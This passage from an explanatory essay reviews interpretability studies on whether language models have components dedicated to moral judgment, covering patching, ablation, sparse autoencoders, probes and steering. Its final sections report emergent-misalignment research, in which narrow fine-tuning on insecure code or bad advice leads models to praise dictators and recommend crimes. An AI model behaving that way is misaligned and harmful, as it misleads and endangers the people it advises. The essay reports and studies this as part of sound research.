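None of the patients in these studies fits the description of someone who has lost a single moral faculty. In their review *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making*, Heinzelmann, Ugazio and Tobler (2012) treat the apparent lack of an exclusively moral region as evidence against universal moral grammar, though they allow that single-cell recordings might still reveal one. Their conclusion seems right for a faculty that has its own brain region, but it is too strong for Mikhail's theory, which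 describes what the mind computes and could be true of a faculty spread over regions that also do other work. An injury would rarely remove such a faculty without damaging many other abilities.

A selective loss of moral judgment could also have gone unnoticed. Damage from strokes and aneurysms follows the blood vessels, and four of Koenigs and colleagues' six patients had bled from the same artery, so researchers have examined some regions repeatedly and others hardly at all. Doctors also do not routinely test moral judgment after a brain injury. A patient who no longer saw anything wrong with theft, but remained polite and afraid of the police, might go home without anyone discovering the change.

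A better search would ask patients with many kinds of brain injury two questions about the same acts, such as how wrong it was to poison a friend's coffee and how foolish it was. Both questions require patients to understand the poisoner's plan and its likely consequences. A patient who could answer only the question about foolishness would be much better evidence for a moral faculty than anyone in the studies so far.

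## Do language models have components dedicated to moral judgment?

Comparing judgments of wrongness with judgments of foolishness is much easier in language models than in patients with brain injuries, because few researchers will ever find enough suitable patients. In a model, researchers can switch off any component, repeat the same questions, then switch it back on and try another. They know exactly what they removed, and the model has no time to adapt to the loss. Several groups have used these methods to look for components for moral judgment, and most reported finding some. The best-controlled study suggests that these components mostly do a more general job.

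### Changing one part at a time

Given the prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", a language model may assign a higher probability to "justified" than to "wrong" as the next word. If "for a dying child" is replaced with "for a quick profit", "wrong" should become more probable than "justified". Some components must carry information about which phrase appeared to the last word, "morally", where the model makes its prediction.

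Activation patching can show which components do this. Researchers copy each attention head's output, one head at a time, from the run on the phrase about the child into the run on the phrase about profit, changing nothing else. If the answer moves towards "justified", that head carries some of the information that leads the model to rate the first theft as more acceptable.

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, measure the answer with a score, S. They add up the probabilities of 14 approving words, such as "acceptable", and subtract those of 14 disapproving ones, such as "wrong". The effect of a head is

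e = S(worse phrase, with the head's output copied from the better phrase) − S(worse phrase)

Suppose S is 0.3 for the dying child and −0.4 for the profit, so the model's preference for the child is 0.7. If copying one head's output raises the profit's score from −0.4 to −0.33, that head's effect is 0.07.

Patching shows that a component can change the model's answer, but not that the answer depends on it. To test that, researchers ablate, or remove, the component. They either set its output to zero or replace it with its average over many prompts. Using the average deletes the information about this prompt but gives later layers a more normal input than zero would. If the preference falls from 0.7 to 0.5, ablation has removed 29 per cent of it.

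Neurons, the small units that transform the list of numbers at each position, are harder to interpret, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A neuron that responds to both competitive sports and strategic competition, for example, might be active when a model reads about the prisoner's dilemma, whether or not the model treats it as a moral problem. Researchers try to get around this with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that they train to describe the hidden states of one layer. It approximates each hidden state h as a weighted sum:

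h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each d is a direction called a feature, and each a is that feature's activation. There may be thousands of features, but for any one hidden state almost all the activations are zero. Researchers hope that each feature will represent something recognisable, such as medicine or theft. But the features together only approximate the hidden state, so anyone who looks only at them will miss whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

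### Neurons labelled moral

In *Mapping Moral Reasoning Circuits in Large Language Models*, Schacht and Lanquillon (2025) wrote pairs of opposing statements about six moral foundations. In one pair, the first statement says people should always help a stranger in distress, and the second says they may ignore the stranger. They counted a neuron as moral if it was more active for the moral statement in at least 55 to 60 per cent of pairs and the difference in activity exceeded a small threshold. When they set neurons linked to care to zero, some models gave less empathetic answers. Doing the same to neurons linked to purity sometimes made the text less coherent, because some of them also responded to punctuation or sentence structure.

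A threshold of 55 per cent is so low that, with 50 pairs, a neuron with no preference would pass it about a quarter of the time by chance, and these models have very many neurons. The threshold for the size of the difference would remove some of these false positives, but probably not all. Schacht and Lanquillon used a small set of morally neutral statements as controls.

Liga and Yu (2025), in *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?*, intervened more directly on a single model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They compared prompts such as "Lying to save lives is morally" and "Lying to save face is morally", found the neurons in two late layers whose activity differed most at the last word, and raised or lowered that activity. Changing five neurons per layer shifted the model towards the intended answer for all 284 pairs. But they chose the neurons separately for each pair, so the result is not evidence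 for a fixed set of moral neurons. They also counted any shift above a fairly low threshold, even if the model's preferred answer stayed the same.

The controls were neutral prompts, such as "The capital of France is", which the model completed the same way with and without the intervention. This shows that the intervention didn't damage the model's output in general. But an intervention that made everything seem better, from theft to bad weather, might also have passed this test, because the name of a capital city is neither good nor bad.

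Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, told models to answer everyday questions as someone who held a certain value, such as a love of freedom, or as someone who held the opposite value. They then selected neurons whose probability of being active differed by at least 3 percentage points between the two roles. In each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, at most 57 of the 14,336 neurons (fewer than 0.4 per cent) met this standard. Amplifying the neurons for a value and suppressing those for its opposite made the model's answers express the value more strongly. The same changes to equal numbers of random neurons made little difference.

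Comparing the selected neurons with random ones helps rule out that interfering with any neurons would have the same effect. But it is weak evidence that the selected neurons are specifically moral, because most random neurons probably have little influence on any given answer. The values also came from a general survey by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz that includes creativity and enjoying life, so many of the selected neurons may have had nothing to do with right and wrong.

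In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) used other AI systems' descriptions of the model's neurons. About 5 per cent of the neurons their software selected across 54 moral prompts had descriptions related to ethics. When they ranked neurons by activity, the highest-ranked ethics-related neuron was typically third for trolley problems and ninth for role-plays and other moral questions. They did not intervene on any neurons, and note that neither a small share nor a high rank shows how much a neuron contributes to the answer.

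Several of these studies have the same weakness as the brain-scanning studies that compared responses to "We break the law when necessary" and "Stones are made of water". Moral prompts differ from neutral ones in so many ways that a component could respond differently to them without being specialised for morality.

### Three ways to make a component look moral

Liga and colleagues, two of whom ran the 2025 experiment on lying, began with a similar search. They used 73 moral pairs and 32 descriptive ones, such as "The weather in Paris during summer is typically" and the same phrase with "winter". At first, 442 of the 512 heads in Llama-3.2-1B seemed specialised for morality, because they had significantly larger effects on moral pairs than on descriptive ones. The researchers identified three errors that can produce results like this.

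One is to compare the raw sizes of effects. Averaged over all the heads in that model, effects were 2.25 times as large on the moral pairs, so almost any head would seem to prefer them. The remedy is to calculate each head's share of the total:

share of a head = |effect of that head| ÷ sum of |effects| of all heads

Suppose the effects of all heads add up to 1.4 on a moral pair and 0.6 on a weather pair. A head with an effect of 0.07 on the moral pair and 0.03 on the weather pair has more than twice as much effect on the moral pair, but its share of the total is 5 per cent in both cases. Its effect is larger on the moral pair only in proportion to the larger total.

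Another error is to put the control phrases in a different frame (the fixed words around the phrase) from the moral phrases. The moral prompts ended in "is morally" and the controls in neutral words such as "is typically", so anything that responded to the ending would look as if it responded to the content. When the researchers compared the moral pairs with 81 pairs about other norms that also ended in "is morally", the figure fell from 2.25 to 1.03. The new pairs also differed from the weather pairs in content and answer words, so the frame may not account for the whole change.

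The third error is to test components on the same examples used to select them. If 500 people each toss a coin 20 times, the ten with the most tails will have an impressive record, but it won't continue when they toss again. Liga and Yu acknowledged a similar problem in 2025, because they had chosen the strength of their intervention using the same pairs on which they reported results. Testing on new examples solves most of this problem, but attention heads chosen on moral pairs may still do slightly better on other moral pairs merely because those pairs share topics and wording. Liga and colleagues therefore also chose heads using pairs about other norms, to see whether those heads favoured their own kind of pair just as much.

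### Theft, bad manners and a forgotten tent

After this first search, Liga and colleagues still had ten heads in each model that seemed the most responsive to moral prompts. There were three plausible explanations. The heads might respond to moral content, they might take part in judging conduct by any standard, or they might respond to the word "morally". To separate these, the researchers wrote new pairs of phrases that differed by only a word or a few:

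| Standard | Example of a better and a worse version | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | comforting / mocking a crying child at the playground | 80 |
| Prudence | inspecting / forgetting the tent before a first camping trip | 37 |
| Etiquette | greeting / avoiding the host on arriving at a party | 22 |
| Aesthetics | trimming / hacking the hedges of a historic mansion | 24 |
| Evidence | verifying / trusting a surprising statistic before citing it | 24 |
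| None (descriptive) | the harvest after steady rain / severe drought | 40 |

Five people who did not know the intended categories rated 242 pairs. The researchers kept a pair only if at least four raters agreed on which version was better and on whether the standard was moral, some other norm, or none, which left 227 pairs. The raters also scored how moral the difference was on a scale from 0 to 3. The moral pairs averaged 2.8 and the pairs about other norms averaged 0.2, although the phrases in both groups had the same form and length.

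The researchers gave every phrase to 14 open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect. These were seven models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, each in a basic version and a version trained to follow instructions. Some prompts ended in "is morally" and others only in "is". The researchers wrote down three predictions before running the models on the new pairs. Heads for moral content should have a larger share of the effect on moral pairs with either ending. Heads for the word "morally" should lose most of their influence when it is absent. Heads for normative judgment in general should have about the same share for every norm, with either ending.

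The results fit general normative judgment much better than the other two explanations. With "morally" in the prompt, the ratio of the ten heads' share of the effect on moral pairs to their share on pairs about other norms averaged 1.00 across the models (97.5 per cent confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, it averaged 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), so the heads had a slightly smaller share on moral pairs. Both intervals fall between 0.8 and 1.25, the range the researchers had decided in advance would mean no meaningful moral specificity. Without "morally", the heads still had four to five times the share of ten random heads, so they were not simply detecting the word.

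Ablation gave much the same answer. This table shows how much of the models' preference for the better version disappeared when the researchers removed the ten heads:

| Prompt | Loss on moral pairs | Loss on other norms |
|---|---|---|
| Two example sentences, then the phrase and "is morally" | 23% | 28% |
| Two example sentences, then the phrase and "is" | 18% | 21% |
| The phrase and "is", with no examples | 24% | 22% |
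| A plain question about whether it is good or bad | 30% | 35% |
| The phrase and "is socially" | 37% | 35% |

The last three rows use a slightly different measure from the first two, so comparisons across a row are safer than comparisons down a column. In every row, removing the heads impaired judgments about tents and party hosts roughly as much as it impaired judgments about cruelty.

The researchers also used 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, a standard set of moral test questions written by others. In one scenario, the narrator trains an enormous dog to shake hands; in another, the narrator smothers a crying baby. Removing the ten heads reduced the difference in score between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37 to 39 per cent, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for ten random heads. The heads are therefore important for judgments that nearly everyone would call moral, even though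 they are not specialised for such judgments.

The heads may not be specialised for norms either. Their share of the effect at first seemed about a fifth larger on pairs about norms than on descriptive pairs, but all the descriptive pairs were about things, such as harvests. The researchers then wrote pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person whom nobody is judging, such as winning or losing a village raffle. Without the word "morally", the heads' share of the effect was the same on these pairs as on pairs about norms.

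### A localised circuit for good and bad

Ten heads are 2 per cent of the 512 in Llama-3.2-1B, and they influence these judgments far more than ten heads chosen at random. The evaluation of good and bad is therefore localised to some extent in these models. But the ten heads are only the core of a larger circuit, since most of the preference usually remains without them. The mechanism also handles cruelty in the same way as clumsy hedge-trimming and lost raffles, so it is too general to be a moral module.

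A separate moral circuit might exist among the other heads, so Liga and colleagues also chose ten heads using half of the new moral pairs and tested them on the other half. With "morally" in the prompt, these heads' share on moral pairs was 1.04 times their share on pairs about other norms. For heads chosen on the other norms, the share on those norms was 1.01 times the share on moral pairs. Without "morally", the two ratios were 0.99 and 1.12. They did not find a set of heads more specialised for morality than we would expect from this kind of selection.

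The most serious objection is that heads mainly move information from one position to another. Separate mechanisms might identify mocking a child as cruel and forgetting a tent as foolish, then send both results through the same heads. Hauser and colleagues could therefore argue that the moral processing happens before the heads are involved. Liga and colleagues concede that patching cannot show exactly what a head computes.

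Their results for neurons weaken this objection but don't fully answer it. In the late layers of every model, the neurons whose activity changed when a moral phrase went from acceptable to unacceptable were largely the same ones that changed for other norms (correlations of 0.70 to 0.94). The researchers also used half of the pairs to find neurons that distinguished moral pairs from the rest, then removed those neurons and tested the models on the other half. In four Llama models, this reduced the moral preference by 5 to 9 per cent and left the other judgments almost unchanged, but only when the word "morally" was absent. If these models have separate components for moral judgment earlier in their processing, the neurons found so far account for little of them.

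### Features that follow the word

Sparse autoencoders had seemed to provide better evidence for moral components. Liga and colleagues applied 14 of them to seven of the models, and in each autoencoder found between 37 and 222 features that distinguished the original moral prompts from neutral ones. Then they swapped the last words of the prompts. In one autoencoder, the average activation of 91 such features on moral prompts fell from 0.150 to 0.007 when "typically" replaced "morally" at the end. On neutral prompts, the average rose from 0.001 to 0.096 when "morally" replaced the usual ending.

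The new pairs confirmed, in all 14 autoencoders, that the features were mostly detecting the last word of the prompt. When the prompt ended with "morally", descriptive phrases activated the features 70 to 99 per cent as much as moral phrases did, so a phrase about a rainy season could produce almost the same response as one about cruelty. When the prompt began with "Morally speaking", the features responded hardly more than they did without any moral word.

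Some other features did separate the new moral pairs from pairs about other norms. The researchers could test the effect of removing these features without the word "morally" in 10 autoencoders, and in 4 of them removal reduced the moral preference by 5 to 10 per cent. The autoencoders reconstructed each whole prompt fairly well but captured very little of the difference between the two versions of a pair, so they may have missed more important moral features.

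### Knowing that a matter is moral

The models could identify moral matters when the prompt called for it. Each prompt was a phrase followed by "is a matter of", and for 81 to 92 per cent of prompts, the models gave the highest probability out of the five standards to the one the human raters had chosen. Guessing would match the raters 20 per cent of the time.

This information is present even when the prompt doesn't ask about the standard, but it has only a small effect on the verdict. In the eight smallest models, the researchers found the direction in the hidden states associated with words such as "morality", and removed it or replaced it with the direction for another standard. In seven of the eight, the preference for the better version of a moral pair fell by 2 to 11 per cent, while other preferences fell less or not at all. This is the study's best evidence that something specifically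 moral contributes to the verdict.

The same information could be read from many places. A simple classifier identified the standard from the output of the ten evaluation heads with 83 per cent accuracy, and did equally well with ten random heads. Being able to decode moral information from a component therefore doesn't show that the component uses it. The same caution applies to programs that decode kinds of wrongdoing from brain scans.

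The researchers also wrote 23 "twins". These come close to the comparison of wrongness with foolishness that would be useful in patients. One phrase was "Driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt", and its twin was about the driver's own seatbelt. The harm is the same, but the first case is mainly a moral matter and the second mainly a matter of prudence. Removing the neurons that had seemed specific to moral pairs weakened both judgments about equally in most models. These neurons therefore seem to respond more to the situation, such as a possible car crash, than to whether it is a moral matter. Still, the preference in the models' answers was stronger in the moral case in 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, and weaker in none.

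### Longer answers and larger models

Liga and colleagues' study is a preprint, and its largest model has 14 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The leading commercial systems are probably much larger and may have room for more specialised parts. However, the study's smallest model, with about 1 billion parameters, had the same organisation as its largest, so the results give no sign of a trend towards more specialisation in larger models.

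The short phrases are a more important limitation. The models only had to complete a sentence, whereas someone who asks a chatbot whether to report a colleague's theft may get several paragraphs about loyalty, evidence and the risk to the colleague's family. Even the models trained to follow instructions received plain text instead of their usual chat format, so the results may not show how they would advise anyone.

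The circuit may also be partly a mechanism for producing words of praise and blame. When the models had to choose between two phrases labelled A and B, removing the ten heads still reduced the preference on moral pairs by a median of 24 per cent. But this reduction was larger than that from every random set of heads in only 6 of the 14 models. Some models apparently rely on other components when they make a choice without describing it as good or bad.

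### Evidence for more specialised parts

A few other studies come closer to finding moral specialisation. In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci looked for points inside a model where the pathways for different ethical frameworks come together and then separate. When they blocked the unwanted branches, the model reasoned more often within the framework they wanted. If this result is correct, parts of a model can affect which kind of moral argument it gives. We would still need to know whether the same branches also separate different kinds of argument about non-moral subjects, such as investments or chess.

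*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) found sparse autoencoder features with clear links to particular moral foundations. Changing the activation of these features while the model ran, known as steering, shifted its answers predictably. The paper describes the mechanisms as partly separate within shared representations. This is compatible with a general evaluation circuit, because a model could have different features for cruelty and disloyalty but use the same attention heads to turn either into a verdict. Liga and colleagues note that, of the earlier studies they cite, only the one by Yu and colleagues compared moral content with another kind of norm.

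In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) report an effect that looks more like a selective injury. They found a direction in Qwen2.5-7B's activations that separated virtuous acts from harmful ones, and reversed it while the model rated sentences. At some layers, this lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68. The model's price estimates for objects in stories about good and bad deeds improved, apparently because the moral content had been distorting them. Moral information is therefore at least partly separable from information about prices. But Cho and colleagues did not test judgments of prudence or manners, which Liga and colleagues found hard to separate from moral ones.

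Language models show much clearer specialisation for some other abilities. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on 46 tasks in six models. Removing the neurons most important for a language task reduced performance on other language tasks by 20.4 per cent, but affected tasks in other domains by less than 0.5 per cent. The models then made grammatical errors but could largely still reason. When neurons for physical reasoning were removed, they reached wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. Liga and colleagues used different measures, but none of their removals revealed nearly as clear a specialisation for morality. Removing the ten heads worsened the models' results on other norms as much as on moral ones, and the more selective removals reduced the moral preference by at most about a tenth.

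## Do language models represent morality as one thing or many?

Liga and colleagues found that mostly the same attention heads help to evaluate cruelty and bad manners, but a model may still represent different kinds of wrong separately. To test this, some researchers compare how a model's hidden states change from one kind of wrong to another. Others train a model to do one bad thing and see whether the rest of its behaviour changes.

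### Probes and cosines

A linear probe is a classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states without changing the model. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The weights also define the direction in hidden-state space along which this total rises fastest.

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, x and y, instead of thousands. Neutral sentences give about (0, 0), sentences about cruelty about (4, 3), and sentences about cheating about (4, −3). Both kinds of wrong raise x, but cruelty raises y while cheating lowers it. Scaled to length 1, the direction from neutral to cruelty is (0.8, 0.6) and the direction from neutral to cheating is (0.8, −0.6). A cruelty probe with weights 0.8 and 0.6 gives a typical cruelty sentence a score of 5, a cheating sentence 1.4 and a neutral sentence 0. With a threshold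 of 2.5, the probe would flag only the cruelty sentence, even though the cheating sentence also scores above zero.

Cosine similarity measures how alike two directions are. For directions of length 1, we multiply the matching numbers and add the results:

cosine = (0.8 × 0.8) + (0.6 × −0.6) = 0.28

A cosine of 1 means the two directions are the same, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they are opposite. If a model had a single detector for anything moral, the cosines between its directions for cruelty, cheating and disloyalty would all be near 1. If it represented them as unrelated, the cosines would be near 0.

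### Five foundations in fourteen models

The widest comparison so far is *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, which covers 14 Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers used about 200 short scenarios for each of five moral foundations (all but liberty) and about 200 breaches of social convention. They calculated a direction for each foundation by subtracting the average hidden state for the breaches from the average for that foundation's scenarios. They tested these directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation.

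In all seven base models, posts about each foundation tended to score higher on that foundation's direction than non-moral posts did. Models therefore pick up some of these distinctions by learning to predict text, before anyone trains them to follow instructions. The separation on real posts is modest, although the researchers call the foundations "highly separable". In the median base model, a random post about authority scores higher on the authority direction than a random non-moral post 61 per cent of the time. For loyalty it is 56 per cent, and guessing would give 50. Even these figures come from whichever layer separated the posts best.

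Moral foundations theory predicts that the foundations form two groups. Care and fairness are "individualizing" because they protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and purity are "binding" because they hold groups together. The models didn't follow this pattern. Loyalty and authority were close together in all 14 models. But purity was far from the other foundations in 12, and fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12. In one Llama model, purity was 0.82 standard deviations from authority, while loyalty was only 0.07 from it.

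Yu and colleagues warn that this does not directly test the theory as an account of human minds, since training a model to be compliant might make it represent fairness, loyalty and authority more similarly. But they also say the separate directions support theories with several moral concerns over theories based only on harm, such as Gray's. The directions are weak evidence for that, because a model, like a program that decodes brain scans, can distinguish a beating from a desecrated grave by subject matter alone, even if people condemn both as harmful.

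The sparse features raise a similar doubt, because some look more like topics than moral concerns. One feature linked to authority responds to mentions of national leaders, and two linked to purity respond to Christian education for children. Other features divide a foundation sensibly. Within care, for example, there are separate features for physical suffering and emotional distress.

Steering gave clearer results. The researchers added a foundation's direction to the hidden state at one layer while the model answered a questionnaire about moral foundations. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for that foundation rose roughly in proportion to the amount added, and fell when they subtracted the direction instead. The added vector was never more than a fifth of the hidden state's usual size, and steering lowered scores on a general knowledge test by at most 2.25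 percentage points in the 11 models they checked. In 17 of 20 comparisons, steering with the ten sparse features most closely aligned with a foundation had a larger effect than steering with the foundation's own direction.

### What six probes have in common

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained a separate probe for each of six foundations, this time including liberty, in three small OLMo models. Each probe was trained on 32 pairs of sentences, one moral and one neutral, matched for length, structure and topic.

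In the smallest model, the average cosine between the six directions was 0.26, and every pair had a positive cosine. For k directions that are all about equally alike, with an average cosine of c, the single line that fits them best accounts for this share of their variation:

share = [1 + (k − 1)c] ÷ k

The share is 38 per cent for six directions with a cosine of 0.26. It would be 17 per cent if the directions were all at right angles to each other and 100 per cent if they were identical. The foundations therefore have something in common in this model, but they differ more than they overlap.

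For comparison, Reblitz-Richardson built six non-moral probes in the same way, for sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. The average cosine similarity between them was only 0.013. This shows that probes built this way don't always share a component, but the test isn't very demanding, because nobody would expect tense and topic to have much in common. A fairer comparison would use probes for six kinds of illness or six kinds of sport, which would probably share a component too.

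The common part may also be emotional. Moral sentences tend to be more upsetting than their neutral counterparts. Sentiment was the only emotional concept among the six, so the comparison could not show what emotional concepts have in common. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this and suggests adding probes for sentences that are emotional but not moral.

The size of a cosine depends heavily on how researchers find the directions. Contrasting the six non-moral concepts with one shared set of neutral sentences, instead of each with its own matched sentences, raised their average cosine to 0.53, twice the 0.26 for the moral concepts. The moral figure is therefore informative only when compared with one found by the same method.

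These models showed no sign of the individualizing and binding groups either, but the statistical test was very weak. There are only ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three, so the predicted division would fit best by chance one time in ten. In the smallest model, the predicted division never ranked above fourth. Care and purity grouped together most often, although the theory puts them in opposite groups.

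The common part seems to develop before the differences. The average cosine was 0.06 at the start of training, rose to 0.34 after 5,000 steps, then fell slowly to 0.29 by step 36,000.

Both studies found several distinguishable foundations, but neither found the two groups that the theory predicts. Their results differ most on purity, which was separate from the other foundations in most of Yu and colleagues' models but tended to group with care in Reblitz-Richardson's. Loyalty and authority were almost indistinguishable in the larger study. In the smallest OLMo model, however, their cosine similarity was only 0.33 at the layer reported in most detail, though this was the highest of any pair.

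Different models and measures may explain some of this, but the baselines also differed. Comparing moral wrongs with breaches of convention removes whatever the two have in common, while comparing them with neutral sentences leaves it in. Part of the 0.26 could therefore come from the general evaluation of conduct that Liga and colleagues found. Probes for imprudence and bad manners would help to test this, because if so, their directions should share that component.

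### How dilemmas combine foundations

Many real moral problems involve more than one foundation. Reblitz-Richardson used 300 short dilemmas, 20 for each of the 15 pairs of foundations. In one dilemma between care and authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would leave the patient in pain for hours longer.

For each pair of foundations, a new probe learned to tell dilemmas between them from neutral sentences. If the model built a dilemma between care and authority entirely from those two foundations, the dilemma's direction would lie in the plane of the care and authority directions. On average, 11.8 per cent of a dilemma's direction (by squared length) lay in the plane of its own two foundations, compared with 4.4 per cent in the planes of foundations it didn't involve and about 0.1 per cent expected for a random direction. The two foundations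 contributed about equally.

The model represents these dilemmas partly as combinations of foundations, but the foundations leave about 88 per cent of the direction unexplained. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the remainder represents the conflict itself, before the model has resolved it. Writing style is at least as plausible an explanation. The dilemmas were miniature stories while the other sentences were plain statements, and further analysis in the paper suggests that this difference separated the two sets of directions. Stories in which a nurse breaks no rule would be a useful control. Equal contributions from the foundations also don't show that the model is undecided, because the probes learned to recognise dilemmas, not to predict verdicts.

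### Information that a model holds but may not use

As with Liga and colleagues' classifier, finding information with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it. In the example with two numbers, suppose the later layers use only x to produce "wrong" or "fine". A probe could still use y to tell cruelty from cheating perfectly, but that distinction wouldn't affect the verdict.

A probe can also succeed by overfitting. Each of the six foundation probes had 2,049 parameters and only 64 training sentences, so it could have fitted almost any labels. Accuracy on new sentences is better evidence, but each foundation had only 16 of them, and a perfect score on 16 is compatible with a true accuracy of 79 per cent.

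Steering shows that a direction can affect a model's answers, but not always which part of the direction is responsible. Pushing a hidden state one step along the cruelty direction adds 0.8 to x and 0.6 to y. If the model's answers then give more weight to cruelty, the rise in x may be the reason, and it would make them give more weight to cheating too. Yu and colleagues scored each push on the foundation that matched it, so their main result could be due to the change in x or the change in y. A better test of separate moral concerns would change only y and check whether the answers give more weight to cruelty and less to cheating.

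### From insecure code to bad advice

Another way to test whether a model represents morality as one thing is to train it to change its values on one subject and see whether its moral answers on other subjects change too. If all its moral answers depend on a single representation of good and bad, training that alters this representation should affect its answers on every moral topic.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues published an experiment in which they fine-tuned language models, meaning that they trained finished models further on new examples. According to Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, training on 6,000 examples of insecure code could lead a model to praise dictators and recommend crimes when people asked about unrelated subjects. This effect is called emergent misalignment, because nobody had trained the model to give such answers.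 The misaligned share was 20 per cent on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better guide to how far the change spread. Even on the selected questions, most answers were not misaligned, so the training hadn't simply reversed the model's values.

When Betley and colleagues trained models on the same insecure code presented as material for a security course, the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared. The code was just as unsafe, so the effect seems to depend on what the examples imply about the person who wrote it. Nadaf did not reproduce this contrast in a model with 14 billion parameters. Misaligned answers made up 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of responses after training on the insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after training on the course version, the reverse of the earlier result. These rates are low, so the difference may mean little,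 but we can't assume that the contrast holds for every model.

Other researchers have produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) also describes training data in which the assistant expresses unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Bad taste in music is harmless, so if learning it makes a model's other answers harmful, whatever the training changed can't be specific to morality.

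The effect is also fragile. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately. Most of this apparent realignment came from a difference in answer length. After correcting for length, the researchers could repeatedly misalign and realign the models.

### Evidence for a shared persona

Several groups have searched misaligned models for a common internal cause. Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) defined a "misalignment direction" as the difference between a model's hidden states during misaligned and aligned answers. Models trained on different kinds of bad advice had very similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8.

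Two other studies from 2025, which Li and colleagues summarise, link the effect to the character the model portrays. Miles Wang and colleagues found sparse features for a "misaligned persona" that could steer the misbehaviour. Runjin Chen and colleagues compared a model's activity after instructions to be evil or kind, and reported that narrow training moved models along the direction separating the two. A model learns from text by many kinds of people, so it may treat bad advice as evidence about who is speaking and continue in that character on other subjects.

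Nadaf tested this idea in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, starting before any harmful training. The model read the same answers under two instructions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as cautious. Since the answers were identical, any difference in the hidden states had to come from the description of the speaker. These differences were similar across four subjects, including code and sport, with an overlap of 0.51 on a scale where identical sets of directions score 1 and random ones about 0.0008.

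Fine-tuning on harmful examples made 27.7 per cent of the model's answers misaligned. When Nadaf removed the persona directions from the hidden states throughout training, the rate fell to zero, but removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5 per cent. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without any harmful training, raised the rate to as much as 45.4 per cent. These large, well-controlled effects show that a structure already present in the model can produce broad misbehaviour.

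These results don't show that the structure links learning the harmful advice to becoming broadly misaligned. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the harmful advice in its training data, so it may have prevented the model from learning to give bad answers of any kind. When Nadaf removed the directions after training instead, misalignment fell by only 36 per cent. Either other parts of the model were also sustaining it by then, or removal works less well at that stage. The results all come from a single model.

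### Evidence against a common direction

Li and colleagues think that emergent misalignment depends much more on the training data than these accounts suggest. They fine-tuned models on harmful data, using 12 combinations of model and dataset, then tested them on 822 prompts from real conversations with chatbots. Before fine-tuning, they measured the distance between each prompt's hidden state and the average hidden state for the training data. The closer a prompt was to that average, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. They calculated the correlation on averages of up to 20 prompts, at the layer where it was strongest, so it is probably weaker for individual prompts.

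*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that a model's activity before narrow training could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. Both results suggest that misalignment spreads according to how the original model already groups its prompts. Neither explains why harmfulness spreads, since a model could just as well learn to answer similar questions in the style of the training data without becoming harmful.

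Format made a surprisingly large difference. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content the same, the rate of misalignment fell by about half on average. They also compared misalignment directions from models with different training data:

| Training data compared | Base model | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | OLMo | 0.77 |
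| Bad medical advice and insecure code | OLMo | −0.04 |
| Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | Qwen | 0.80 |
| Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | Qwen | 0.46 |
| Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes written as code | Qwen | −0.12 |

Training on dangerous medical advice and training on a fondness for terrible music gave nearly the same direction, but training on the same medical advice in two formats gave much less similar directions. Much of the high cosine similarity that Soligo and colleagues found may therefore come from the shared format of their training sets.

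An OLMo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48 per cent of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered this to 1.30 per cent, but removing the direction from the model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28 per cent. If the same direction had caused the misalignment in both models, the second removal should also have lowered the rate.

This is strong evidence that no single direction controls emergent misalignment in every case. It's weaker evidence against a shared mechanism, because a direction taken from a model's answers reflects every consistent difference between its bad and good answers, including style. Two models could share a mechanism that this measure obscures. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) instead looks for attention heads that recur in three fine-tuned versions of a small Qwen model, and separately tests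 whether heads in the same place have the same effect.

Li and colleagues also reject the idea that the fine-tuned models adopt a general evil persona. Those models' harmfulness decreased with distance from the training data, whereas models that were only instructed to be evil showed no consistent link between the two. This difference may not rule out a persona, though, because an instruction to be evil applies to the whole conversation, while a character learned from medical examples might well appear mostly in conversations that resemble them.

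### Bad values, a bad character or several routes

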